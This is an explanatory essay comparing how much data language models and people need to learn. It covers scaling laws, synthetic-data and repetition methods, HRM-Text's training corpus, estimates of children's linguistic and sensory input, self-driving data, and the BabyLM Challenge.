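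With k equal to 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula predicted the losses of larger models considerably better. It doesn't rescue the case for size, though. Two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever k is, and the condition for the best use of computation is also unchanged. The saving is therefore still (1 + β/α)^(1/β). Putting in the team's values of α and β gives a factor between 2.6 and 8.6, so Patel's conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. (On the original Chinchilla runs, k was much closer to 1.)

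Average loss may still understate how much knowledge a model gains with size, as DeepSeek's two V4 models suggest. A rare fact affects few of the predictions that make up the average, so a larger model could learn many more rare facts without much change in its loss. No published formula gives the size of this effect as models grow.

A scaling law also describes only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to get the most out of a given amount of computation, and assumed text was plentiful. Someone with plenty of computation but little text would train quite differently, which might change the law's constants.

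### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a fixed corpus is to train on it several times. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that four passes over the same text were almost as good as one pass over four times as much text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). After that, the benefit of each further pass shrank quickly.

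Repetition eventually fails because the network overfits. It starts to memorise the wording of its training text, which lowers its loss on that text but raises its loss on new text. Developers can delay this with regularisation, which makes the network less likely to fit details that don't recur elsewhere. The usual form is weight decay, which shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step. A parameter then stays large only if training on the text keeps moving it away from zero.

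In 2025, Konwoo Kim and three colleagues studied how far this could go with unlimited computation. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, adjusting the number of epochs and the weight decay to find the best model. Its loss was 3.55, according to Kim and colleagues' 2026 paper on synthetic data.

The group did better with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same text. Each model starts from different random numbers and is trained on the text in a different order, so the models make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels part of the error. As models are added, the loss falls toward a limit that the group estimates at 3.31, and doubling the number of models roughly halves the remaining gap.

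The 2026 paper makes it possible to express this drop in loss as an amount of text. In that paper, a loss 0.14 lower than the single model's is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much web text, and one about 0.21 lower to having 1.80 times as much. On the same scale, the ensemble's limit is equivalent to having about twice as much text. An ensemble requires training many models and, unless somebody condenses them into one, running all of them for every answer.

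Diffusion language models train on a different task each time they pass over the same text. A program hides a random selection of the words in a passage, and the network fills them in from the words on both sides. The next pass hides a different selection, whereas an ordinary model has the same predictions to make in every epoch. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that diffusion models do better than ordinary ones when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. However, the diffusion models need many more passes, and the experiments used small corpora.

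### Making more text from the same source

A model can also write new training text based on the old. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a program searches the corpus for pairs of similar documents, such as two articles about the same kind of engine fault. The researchers then train a model to produce one document of each pair from the other, which requires it to infer what the two have in common. Finally, the model writes new documents related to those throughout the corpus, and the researchers train on the old and new text together.

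This method uses relations between documents, which ordinary pretraining mostly ignores. The team trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Measured against simply repeating the corpus, the method improved question answering by up to about 60 per cent of the gain that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. Returns diminish as text is added, so if accuracy rises by the same amount each time the text doubles, 60 per cent of that gain corresponds to only about six times as much text. The method needs no larger model to write the new text, although the team did use an existing model to find similar documents.

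Kim and colleagues used an outside model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write up to 32 new versions of each web page. The gain from ordinary rephrasing levelled off at the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much text. They improved on this by combining everything derived from one page into a single long "megadoc". One kind joins all the rephrasings end to end and puts the original page last. Another splits the page into pieces and inserts, before each new piece, a passage explaining how that piece follows from the text before it.

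The first kind worked as well as having 1.64 times as much web text, and the second as well as having 1.80 times as much. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first, perhaps because predicting a detailed page from a loose summary is harder and more instructive than the reverse. Megadocs also reduced overfitting, so the best number of passes over the original pages rose from 16 to 32. Most of their widening advantage over ordinary rephrasing came from this longer training.

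These gains add to those from ensembles. The new text lowered the ensemble's limit by at least another 0.12, which by the conversion above would bring the total reduction in the text needed to nearly threefold.

The outside model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million in the experiment. It could be passing on knowledge from that text as well as rephrasing the page it was given. Kim and colleagues reply that the gains were larger for a model five times as big, which had less to learn from a stronger writer. They also cite earlier work in which the same Llama model improved its recall of a small set of documents by training on its own rephrasings of them. Both are good reasons to think some of the gain doesn't come from Llama's outside knowledge, although a model trained on only 200 million tokens couldn't do the rewriting itself.

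Yu and Xiong report larger gains from a system that adapts to what the model still has to learn. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla formula recommends. When repeating the text stopped helping, they used reinforcement learning to improve a second model that rewrites the corpus. It was rewarded for rewrites that were clear, stayed faithful to the source and contained material the first model had not yet absorbed. The first model then resumed training on the new text, and the cycle repeated about three times. Measured by the amount of unrepeated text needed for the same result, the method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition.

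Yu and Xiong measured this by accuracy on nine standard tests, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Kim and colleagues, who measured loss on ordinary web pages. The choice of measure probably matters. At the two larger sizes, the rewritten corpus beat an equal amount of fresh human text. If rewriting only helped the model absorb its source more thoroughly, fresh text should have been at least as good. The system also turned documents into questions and answers, and it assessed what the model still had to learn partly from a collection of such exercises, so some of the gain may come from practice at the kind of task in the tests. Outside models also helped, since one was the starting point for the rewriting model and others evaluated its output.

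### Training on patterns before words

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to teach a network useful skills before training it on any language. They used moving patterns on a grid. Each cell takes one of a few values, and at every step a rule sets its next value from those of its neighbours. The rule is a small neural network with random parameters, and each pattern has a new rule. A model can't predict the grids from memory, so it has to infer the rule from the first few grids and apply it to the rest. In principle, that skill should also help with language.

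After training on only 164 million tokens of such patterns, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters had up to 6 per cent lower perplexity on text and reached a given level of performance up to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a 6 per cent reduction is a fall in loss of about 0.06. Judging by the earlier table, it would take a lot more ordinary text to get the same fall.

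Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment and at first found nearly the same improvement, 5.4 per cent. They then used much smaller random numbers to represent each token at the start of training. Both models improved, but the one without the patterns improved more, and the gap closed. Much of the reported gain apparently came from comparing the method with a model whose starting numbers were too large.

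When the team tuned each method separately and gave the patterns extra computation, the patterns still helped a model with 336 million parameters that had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text. By a billion tokens the advantage had disappeared. When the total computation was fixed, ordinary text always gave a loss at least as low, even if the same 100 million tokens had to be repeated. The models also forgot most of what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

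Good habits learned in advance therefore seem to matter only when text is very scarce. The result has limited relevance to developers, who have trillions of tokens, but it should interest anyone comparing machines with people, because a child hears close to 100 million tokens.

### What the savings cost and where they stop

| Method | Largest models tested | Reported saving in text | Main extra cost |
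|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the corpus | 9 billion parameters | nearly 4-fold | four times the training of one pass |
| Ensembles | 300 million | about 2-fold (converted from loss) | training and running many models |
| Megadocs | 300 million for the main result | 1.8-fold | writing 32 passages for each page |
| Adaptive rewriting | 2 billion | 3.4- to 5.2-fold over repetition | repeatedly retraining the writer |
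| Bootstrapped pretraining | 6 billion | perhaps 6-fold over repetition | training a writer and generating text |
| Cellular automata | 3 billion | none with equal computation | an extra stage of training |

Every real saving of text in the table comes from using more computation. That makes sense for a developer who has idle chips and no more good text. It also counts as better sample efficiency, because that measure ignores computation.

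The evidence comes from training runs much smaller than those for the models people use. Kim and colleagues worked with 200 million tokens, and Yu and Xiong with at most 4 billion. Only bootstrapped pretraining was tested with a trillion, which is about 3 per cent of what DeepSeek used for its V4 models. Gains at small scale can disappear as the corpus grows, as those from cellular automata did. They can also grow, and Kim and colleagues' larger model benefited more, so it is unclear whether the gains would shrink or grow at full scale.

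Multiplying the reductions from each method gives a generous upper estimate of what they could achieve together. It is only a rough guide, because the studies compare their methods with different baselines, and several of the methods work partly by delaying overfitting, so combining them may help less than their separate results suggest. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model reduces the text needed by a factor of about 7, and the best result from adaptive rewriting reduces it by another factor of about 5. The combined reduction would be a factor of about 37, far short of a thousand.

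### HRM-Text and the missing trillions

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appeared to show a much larger saving. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters from scratch on 40 billion distinct tokens, in 46 hours on 16 chips, for about $1,500. It scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU and 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, which put it in the range of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They say it used 100 to 900 times fewer training tokens than those models.

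The figure of 900 comes from a comparison with Qwen3.5 2B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens. HRM-Text processed some of its text more than once, for a total of 60 billion tokens, and counting those repeats lowers the ratio to 600. Even 600 would be far beyond anything in the table above, so it is worth finding out what produced it.

Part of it came from the design. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. HRM-Text reuses two blocks of layers. It updates the "fast" block three times and the "slow" block once, then runs the whole cycle again. It therefore does about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary transformer of the same size.

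HRM-Text was also trained differently. Its corpus contained only instructions paired with responses, with no ordinary web pages, and the loss counted only the words of the response. When processing an instruction, the network could use the words on both sides of each word, as models trained to fill in missing words do.

Wang and colleagues tested these changes one at a time, always with about the same total computation. An ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, trained to predict both the instructions and the responses, scored 40.6 per cent on MMLU. Training it to predict only the responses raised this to 47.7, and letting the network read instructions in both directions raised it to 53.2. Switching to the new design raised it to 60.7. But an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, which needs about as much computation, reached 56.7 on the same 60 billion tokens. That is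 within eight points of Qwen3.5 2B, which scored 64.5, with about a six-hundredth of the tokens. The new design added another four points. Most of the apparent saving must therefore come from the training text and how the team trained the model on it.

Other models generated a good part of that training text. The team drew its material from a pool of 176.5 billion tokens, about 31 billion of them in groups that the paper labels as wholly or partly synthetic. The largest of these groups consists of rewritten Wikipedia articles. The synthetic share of the final corpus was probably higher, because the team tightly limited how much it took from each task in the largest collection of non-synthetic exercises.

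Very large models wrote some of the training text. Nvidia used Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, to produce the solutions in OpenMathInstruct-2, one of the mathematics collections. The answers in OpenThoughts2 came from DeepSeek-R1, and Wang and colleagues removed the long reasoning from them but kept the conclusions. A model that learns from worked solutions needs less text than the models that produced them, so the 40 billion tokens should not be taken as the amount of text from which such an ability can arise.

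The corpus also resembled the tests. FLAN, one of its main sources, consists of existing sets of questions rewritten as instructions, including the training questions for several of the tests used to compare HRM-Text with other models. Training on such questions is legitimate, but it gives HRM-Text practice that a model trained mostly on web pages gets only by chance. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the test questions themselves had got into the corpus. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, nearly a third of the questions shared long strings of words with the training text. The model scored 85.5 per cent on those and 81.1 per cent on questions with no overlap, so copying explains only a little of its success on DROP.

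The model does worst on knowledge of the world. On GSM8K it beat every model in the comparison, including ones trained on hundreds of times as much text, but on MMLU it scored below Qwen3.5 2B, Olmo 3 7B and another small model called Ouro. Wang and colleagues say that broad factual knowledge depends more on a model's size and the breadth of its data, and they suggest giving a small reasoning model a separate store of facts to consult. This is what one would expect if a few billion well-chosen examples can teach a model how to work through problems, but individual facts such as birthdays and capital cities still have to be supplied one by one.

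Wang and colleagues' comparisons all used their mixture of instructions and responses, so they don't show whether the design itself learns faster. To find out, someone would have to train the design and a well-tuned transformer on ordinary human writing and plot each one's loss against the amount of text.

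## How much input a person learns from

A person encounters far less language than a language model does, and most of it is speech. Researchers often count the words a child hears with LENA, a small recorder that the child wears in a vest pocket. Its software estimates how many words adults speak within about ten feet of the child. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* explains that the total includes overheard conversation as well as speech to the child. The totals are approximate, because the software and a human transcriber agree about adult words 82 per cent of the time.

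In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published counts of the words heard by children between two months and four years old. Samuel Knoche summarizes their result as a few million words a year in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. At four million a year, a child would hear 48 million words by age twelve. Older children also read, and the BabyLM competition rounds the total up to 100 million. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes the competition's corpora as close in size to what a child hears by age 13.

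The amount of speech children hear varies a great deal. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates the range at about 100,000 to a million words a month. A 20-year-old who had heard speech at the lowest rate and never read would have taken in about 30 million words. One who had heard it at the highest rate, and had also read two or three books a week since childhood, might have taken in 400 million.

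In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, based on hearing or reading about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that rate gives 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, so his total is closer to the number of words than the number of tokens. The table shows the sizes of two recent corpora divided by these estimates, at three quarters of a word per token.

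| Person | Words met | Olmo 3 (5.5 trillion tokens) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (33 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little speech (Frank) | 6 million | 690,000 times as many | 4.1 million times |
| Age 20, little speech, no reading (Frank) | 30 million | 140,000 | 830,000 |
| Age 13 (BabyLM) | 100 million | 41,000 | 250,000 |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 21,000 | 120,000 |
| Age 20, much speech and reading (Frank) | 400 million | 10,000 | 62,000 |

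Published ratios differ mainly because they use different corpus sizes and different estimates of human input. Frank's gap of three to five orders of magnitude is based on models from 2020 to 2023, which were trained on half a trillion to a few trillion tokens. Patel's "close to a million fold" requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, far larger than any developer has disclosed. Knoche writes of roughly four orders of magnitude, but his own figures, 40 trillion tokens and 100 million words, give a ratio of 300,000. The ratio also grows whenever developers use more text, even if the way people learn stays the same.

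None of these is a ratio of sample efficiencies, because the two learners don't end up with the same knowledge. DeepSeek's model can answer questions about law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. The choice of test can even reverse the result. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) notes that even the small GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. If the threshold θ is a low loss on web text, a person may never reach it, however much they read. If θ is learning the rules of a new board game at school, even a child who has heard very little language can reach it, as Frank points out. He also warns that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

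### Counting what the eyes send

Words make up only a small part of what reaches a child's brain. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that the rest makes a child's total input much larger than a language model's. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his sum for a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

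LeCun put the text available for training at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (Lex Fridman Podcast), he concludes that most of what people know comes from observing and acting in the world, and that language carries too little information to replace that experience.

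Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a person may learn far more from a byte of it than from a byte of video. LeCun accepted that video is more redundant but argued that this helps, because a network that learns by prediction needs something predictable. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, a viewer can predict from the earlier frames where it will come out, and learns something if it doesn't come out there. A viewer would learn nothing from a video of random dots, even though it would contain more information per second. This is a good argument for training on video, but it undermines the byte count, because a frame that the viewer could have predicted completely adds bytes but nothing to learn.

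Knoche corrected three of the inputs, the most important being the rate at which each optic nerve fibre carries information. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues showed natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the signals from seven types of ganglion cell, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The average rate for each type was between 6 and 13 bits a second, and the team estimated that a whole human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, whereas LeCun had assumed 80.

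Knoche also counted the second eye as adding only a fifth, because both eyes see much the same scene. Finally, he raised the text corpus to 40 trillion tokens, in line with the largest open models. He did the calculation for a 12-year-old, who has been awake for about 200 million seconds.

| Rate per fibre | Second eye adds | Text | Vision divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits a second | 100% | 10 trillion tokens at 16 bits | 170 |
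| 80 bits | 100% | 40 trillion at 16 bits | 43 |
| 10 bits | 20% | 40 trillion at 16 bits | 4 |
| 10 bits | 20% | 40 trillion at 4 bits | 15 |

The ratio in the third row compares two different kinds of measurement, the estimated information from the eye and the storage space of the text. The last row uses estimated information for both. English carries about one bit of information per character, or about 4 bits per token, whereas a computer uses 16 bits to store each token. On Knoche's best guess, the 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as the corpus contains.

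LeCun has lowered his own ratio too. In a later version, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the text on the Internet and what a four-year-old has seen each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. His original calculation gives the same figure for the child if each fibre carries about one byte a second instead of ten.

The figure of 10 bits a second per fibre is uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites about 2 to 3 bits a second for some rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots, and an average of 21 for one group of guinea pig cells. The result depends even more on where along the visual pathway the bits are counted. According to *The restless brain*, about 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and 10⁴ reach the input layer of the visual cortex. At 10⁴ bits a second, a 12-year-old would have taken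 in about 2 × 10¹² bits, or an eightieth of the information in 40 trillion tokens.

Counting in tokens gives an even lower figure. Gwern points out that successive moments of experience are nearly identical, as when someone sits looking at a screen, and that a picture can be reduced to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. A child who saw a completely new picture every second, at 500 tokens each, would take in 100 billion tokens by the age of twelve. That is within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses up to adulthood, and is a four-hundredth of the corpus.

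Under different reasonable assumptions, a child's sensory input could therefore be 15 times as large as the corpus or 400 times smaller. Nobody has measured how much of that input a learner couldn't already have predicted, which would settle the question. Until someone does, we can't tell from the sensory count whether people learn efficiently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, adds that a fair table would also include the images developers now use to train their models.

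### People who can't see or hear

People who lack the input LeCun counts offer another test of his argument. Patel, Byrnes and Gwern all point out that people born blind grow up about as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks over 99 per cent of sensory data is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the figure. If he is right, a child can go without nearly all of that data and still learn to reason, hold a job and explain tax law. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than his 200 million, since nobody can follow a signed conversation from the next room.

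The strength of the argument depends on how much information the senses other than sight supply. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together double the total, in which case a blind child still receives half of it. If Byrnes is right, a blind child receives about 1 per cent of the total, roughly a seventh of the information in the text corpus. That would remove the 15-fold advantage that was supposed to explain why people need so few words.

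None of the three cites a study. Gwern says that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is normal. Deafblind people would be the strictest test, but many of them could see or hear for a time. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost both senses at 19 months and learned words from the age of six, when her teacher began spelling them into her hand. By then she had spent years handling objects and dealing with her family.

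These cases are good evidence against the view that people need huge amounts of visual data. They don't show that a person could learn from words alone, since a deafblind child can still touch things, move around and find out what happens. The kind of experience may matter even if the number of bits doesn't. Gwern is also sceptical of this, and reports that training networks on pictures or robot movements along with text hasn't greatly reduced the amount of data they need.

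### What a genome can pass on

If sensory input doesn't account for the gap, perhaps children are born with a large head start. Frank lists inheritance as the first of his three explanations, either as core knowledge or as brain wiring that makes certain things quick to learn.

Patel argues that evolution shouldn't count as earlier training because the genome is too small to hold what was learned. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, against terabytes for a leading model. The true figure is about 0.75 gigabytes, or 6 billion bits, because the genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even if the whole genome were about the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses, and evolution can't have set each one individually.

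The genome could still have set many of the connections by rule. A short instruction such as "connect each cell to its neighbours" sets billions of connections, just as a few hundred lines of code define a network with a trillion parameters. But the genome can't hold a large body of separate facts, such as the names of capital cities.

Patel and Knoche both think that evolution instead improved the learning process itself. One candidate for what it improved is the rule by which the brain adjusts its connections. Over decades, researchers have proposed many rules that a brain could plausibly use, but Knoche and Gwern both report that none clearly beats backpropagation. Knoche therefore thinks a better rule is unlikely to explain a gap of many orders of magnitude. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the brain may use a rule that nobody has thought of.

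The other candidate is a set of inborn drives. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that the genome specifies what a brain finds rewarding, such as food, company or surprise, and that these rewards direct a child's attention to what is worth learning. Of these drives, curiosity has the best support. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must do many things correctly before scoring a single point, so a program that learns only from points makes no progress. Agent57, which was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in that game and the other 56 in a well-known set. Such a drive takes little space to write down. However, Agent57 still needed a lot of data, and Knoche expects that the more specialised human drives would be hard to rediscover.

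### Two minutes or twenty

A person's past experience is a much larger head start, and researchers can partly remove it. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tried this with a simple platform game that had ladders, spikes, a key and a door. Knoche describes the versions they made without the familiar cues. In some, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, a patterned background hid which surfaces a player could stand on, things that worked alike no longer looked alike, or the whole scene was turned on its side, so gravity seemed to pull sideways.

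Most of these changes slowed people considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved about almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves. Most of the changes hardly affected a program that learned a smaller version of the game by curiosity, because it had no prior knowledge to rely on, such as what a ladder is for. It slowed down only when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

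Prior knowledge therefore accounted for a factor of at least ten in this game. Its full contribution is probably larger, because players of the hardest version still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key makes something happen. But the gap between people and programs that start with random numbers is often a factor of thousands or more, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the remainder is also due to prior knowledge.

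In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues wrote human assumptions into a program by hand, so that it expected a game to contain objects, physical rules, other agents and goals. It then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. One reader of Knoche's post objected that the program wasn't a deep network, so its success doesn't show how efficiently such networks can learn. Another replied that it shows how much of the human advantage comes from assumptions rather than from a special learning procedure. Both points hold. The right assumptions can make an ordinary learner very quick, but a deep network would have to get them from data.

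### Rehearsing with a learned model

People also think between attempts. Someone who has just crashed a bicycle can replay the moment and imagine braking earlier, without crashing again. A program can do something similar if it learns to predict what each action will lead to.

EfficientZero V2, from 2024, trains a network to predict the next state of a game and the reward from the current state and a possible action. Before each move, it tries a handful of actions inside this model and spends more of its simulations on the promising ones. It also goes back over old experience with its latest model, so it can learn from the same real attempt several times. The Atari 100k test limits the program to 100,000 steps in each game, or about two hours of play. Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 and a mean of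 2.43 over 26 games.

The mean is high because of a few enormous wins. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and Knoche gives examples of games where it did and games where it did not.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
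| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program tends to win games that call for quick reactions and award points frequently. Humans outscored every program in the comparison in nine games, most of which require a player to explore a maze or carry out a long plan before any reward arrives. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who has to collect clues and return stolen goods, and a person understands the task from the pictures. This fits Dubey's result, since planning can help a program make the most of what it has seen but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognize a clue.

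Byrnes doesn't accept that rehearsal makes such programs as efficient as people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes says he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory takes in barely anything else at the time, so rehearsal uses up part of a human lifetime rather than adding to it.

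The definition of sample efficiency used so far ignores computation, so the imagined games don't count as data and Knoche is right to leave them out. That definition is the relevant one for a developer who has run out of text. But someone who wants to know whether the brain has a better learning procedure also has to compare how much rehearsal each learner needed, because a person who plays a game for two hours can't imagine millions of other games in that time.

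### Choosing what to learn

Children can also affect what they learn from. They point at things, put them in their mouths and ask what they are called, and adults adjust their answers. Frank includes this interaction among his three explanations because adults often use a small vocabulary and short sentences with children, while a model reads text that strangers wrote for each other. A framework that Caroline Rowland and colleagues published in 2025 makes this interaction central. It proposes that children learn language quickly because of how they learn, not how much they hear, according to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025). The institute says a person who learned at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper limit of a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words.

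In theory, a learner who chooses their own examples can need far fewer of them. For example, if a metal melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range can find the melting point to within a degree in ten tests. Someone given results for random temperatures needs about 2,000, because most of them fall far from the answer. The advantage grows with the precision required, so there is no obvious limit to how much of the gap it could explain.

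Gwern doubts that children's choice of what to learn from explains much, because they don't choose methodically. They watch the same video hundreds of times. Gwern's mother remembers him spending weeks on his first Mario game making the character jump into a pit, because he found the sound so funny. An adult with a new device usually explores it more systematically than a child does. Knoche likewise thinks that most of what a child learns comes without anything like a curriculum.

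A child who asks "what's that?" about one unfamiliar animal may learn more than from an hour of random pictures. Neither Frank nor the institute quantifies this benefit, so interaction is a plausible explanation, but how much it explains is unknown. It is also hard to reconcile with Frank's lower limit, because children who hear a tenth as much speech as others presumably get less conversation of every kind, yet they too learn to reason about new tasks.

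### Twenty hours behind the wheel

The example people cite most often is learning to drive. LeCun and Patel both say that a teenager learns in about 20 hours, while companies have worked on self-driving cars for years, using enormous amounts of data. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what one counts. The table converts miles to hours at 30 miles an hour, using Knoche's figures for the two companies.

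| Learner | Experience counted | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager | driving lessons | 20 |
| Teenager | all waking time up to 16 | 93,000 |
| Waymo | 200 million driverless miles | 6.7 million |
| Tesla | 10 billion miles with supervised software | 330 million |

Tesla's fleet has over 16 million times as much experience as a teenager gets from driving lessons alone. Knoche calls that comparison unfair because the lessons come after almost two decades of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel anticipates this objection and says that even with the 16 years included, the companies have needed three or four orders of magnitude more data. In the table, Tesla's figure fits that claim, at about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, but Waymo's real miles come to only about 70 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting them would raise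 its figure. Miles driven also aren't the same as data used for training, since most hours on a clear road contain nothing new.

A self-driving car also has to meet a higher standard than a teenage driver. A teenager who passes the test may drive alone, although new drivers have many more accidents than experienced ones. A company that put a million cars on the road with a beginner's accident rate would soon have to withdraw them. To meet the higher standard, the car has to learn to handle rare events, and collecting examples of those takes the most miles.

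Knoche adds that a car has to carry its own computer. The one in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the driver's brain is several thousand times as large. Since larger networks need less data, a small one may need many more miles to learn to drive as well.

Byrnes replied that he meant to compare a person with any general learning program that exists today, given the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car with little instruction. He had never meant to compare 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data. He thinks his comparison is fair because both learners have the same data available. He argues that the program won't drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did.

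Knoche conceded that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new situations. But he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over a thousand times the memory in a Tesla. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life, so success would largely answer the complaint about data.

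Byrnes's version is the better test because it gives both learners prior experience and then tests them on the same skill. His argument that nobody has passed it is weaker evidence than an experimental result would be. Companies had good reasons not to try, including the size of the computer needed, and a failure could be due to a small network as well as a poor algorithm. Knoche's 60 per cent is a guess about an experiment that nobody has run.

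### Three conclusions from the same gap

Patel argues that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models, and that evolution, the senses and size can't explain the difference. He also argues that a head start can't fully explain it, because trained models still learn new skills slowly. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each kind of office work, while no educated person needs a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. He thinks the models can still be useful, because a developer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations.

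Byrnes agrees that something important is missing and expects it to be an algorithm. He guesses that a machine with human abilities could run on a single gaming graphics card, and could even learn everything it needs on one. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how little data the brain needs. He rejects the view that the brain is an enormous language model whose size lets it learn from less data, though he grants that the view is consistent. His reasons are that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's.

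Knoche thinks most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair. He says larger networks, learned world models, rehearsal and better use of text will close the rest, but nearly all of these need extra computation. He therefore expects that training such a machine would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer graphics card could provide. His post originally said that Byrnes and another writer drew nearly opposite conclusions from the gap. After Byrnes objected, Knoche changed it to say that the two agree about what is missing but disagree about what that means for the future.

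Knoche is persuasive about games and driving, where people bring years of relevant experience that the usual comparison leaves out. He is less persuasive about language, where he relies on the sensory stream and the size of the brain. The sensory stream could be far smaller than the corpus, and under the published scaling laws the brain's size would reduce the data needed by too little. Neither explanation helps much with plain facts. Sixteen years of sights and sounds don't teach a person that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and genes don't encode it. A student can usually learn it from a few mentions, while the small models trained on Wikipedia needed roughly a hundred or more to have an even chance of getting such a fact right.

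## Models trained on as much language as a child hears

A more direct way to compare machines with children is to train a model on about as much language as a child hears and see what it learns. Researchers have competed to do this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. MIT Technology Review's *Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why* (2026) describes AI as only the second thing, after human children, that can learn a human language to full fluency. The models behind that claim were trained on trillions of words, while BabyLM competitors use 100 million or fewer to see how close a model can come to that fluency.

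### What the models read and what the tests measure

The competition has two main tracks. Models in the Strict track may learn from up to 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by the age of 12 or 13. The limit in the Strict-Small track is 10 million, about as many as a child encounters in the first two to five years. Entrants can use any network design. In the first two rounds, they could also train on the text as many times as they liked.

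The organisers supply a corpus for each track, and they changed the mixture after the first year. Entrants have since been free to build their own corpus.

| Source in the 100-million-word corpus | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech to children | 4 million words | 29 million |
| Other conversation | 9 million | 9 million |
| Film subtitles | 31 million | 20 million |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 million | none |
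| Books, many of them for children | 18 million | 26 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 million | 15 million |
| Full English Wikipedia | 10 million | none |

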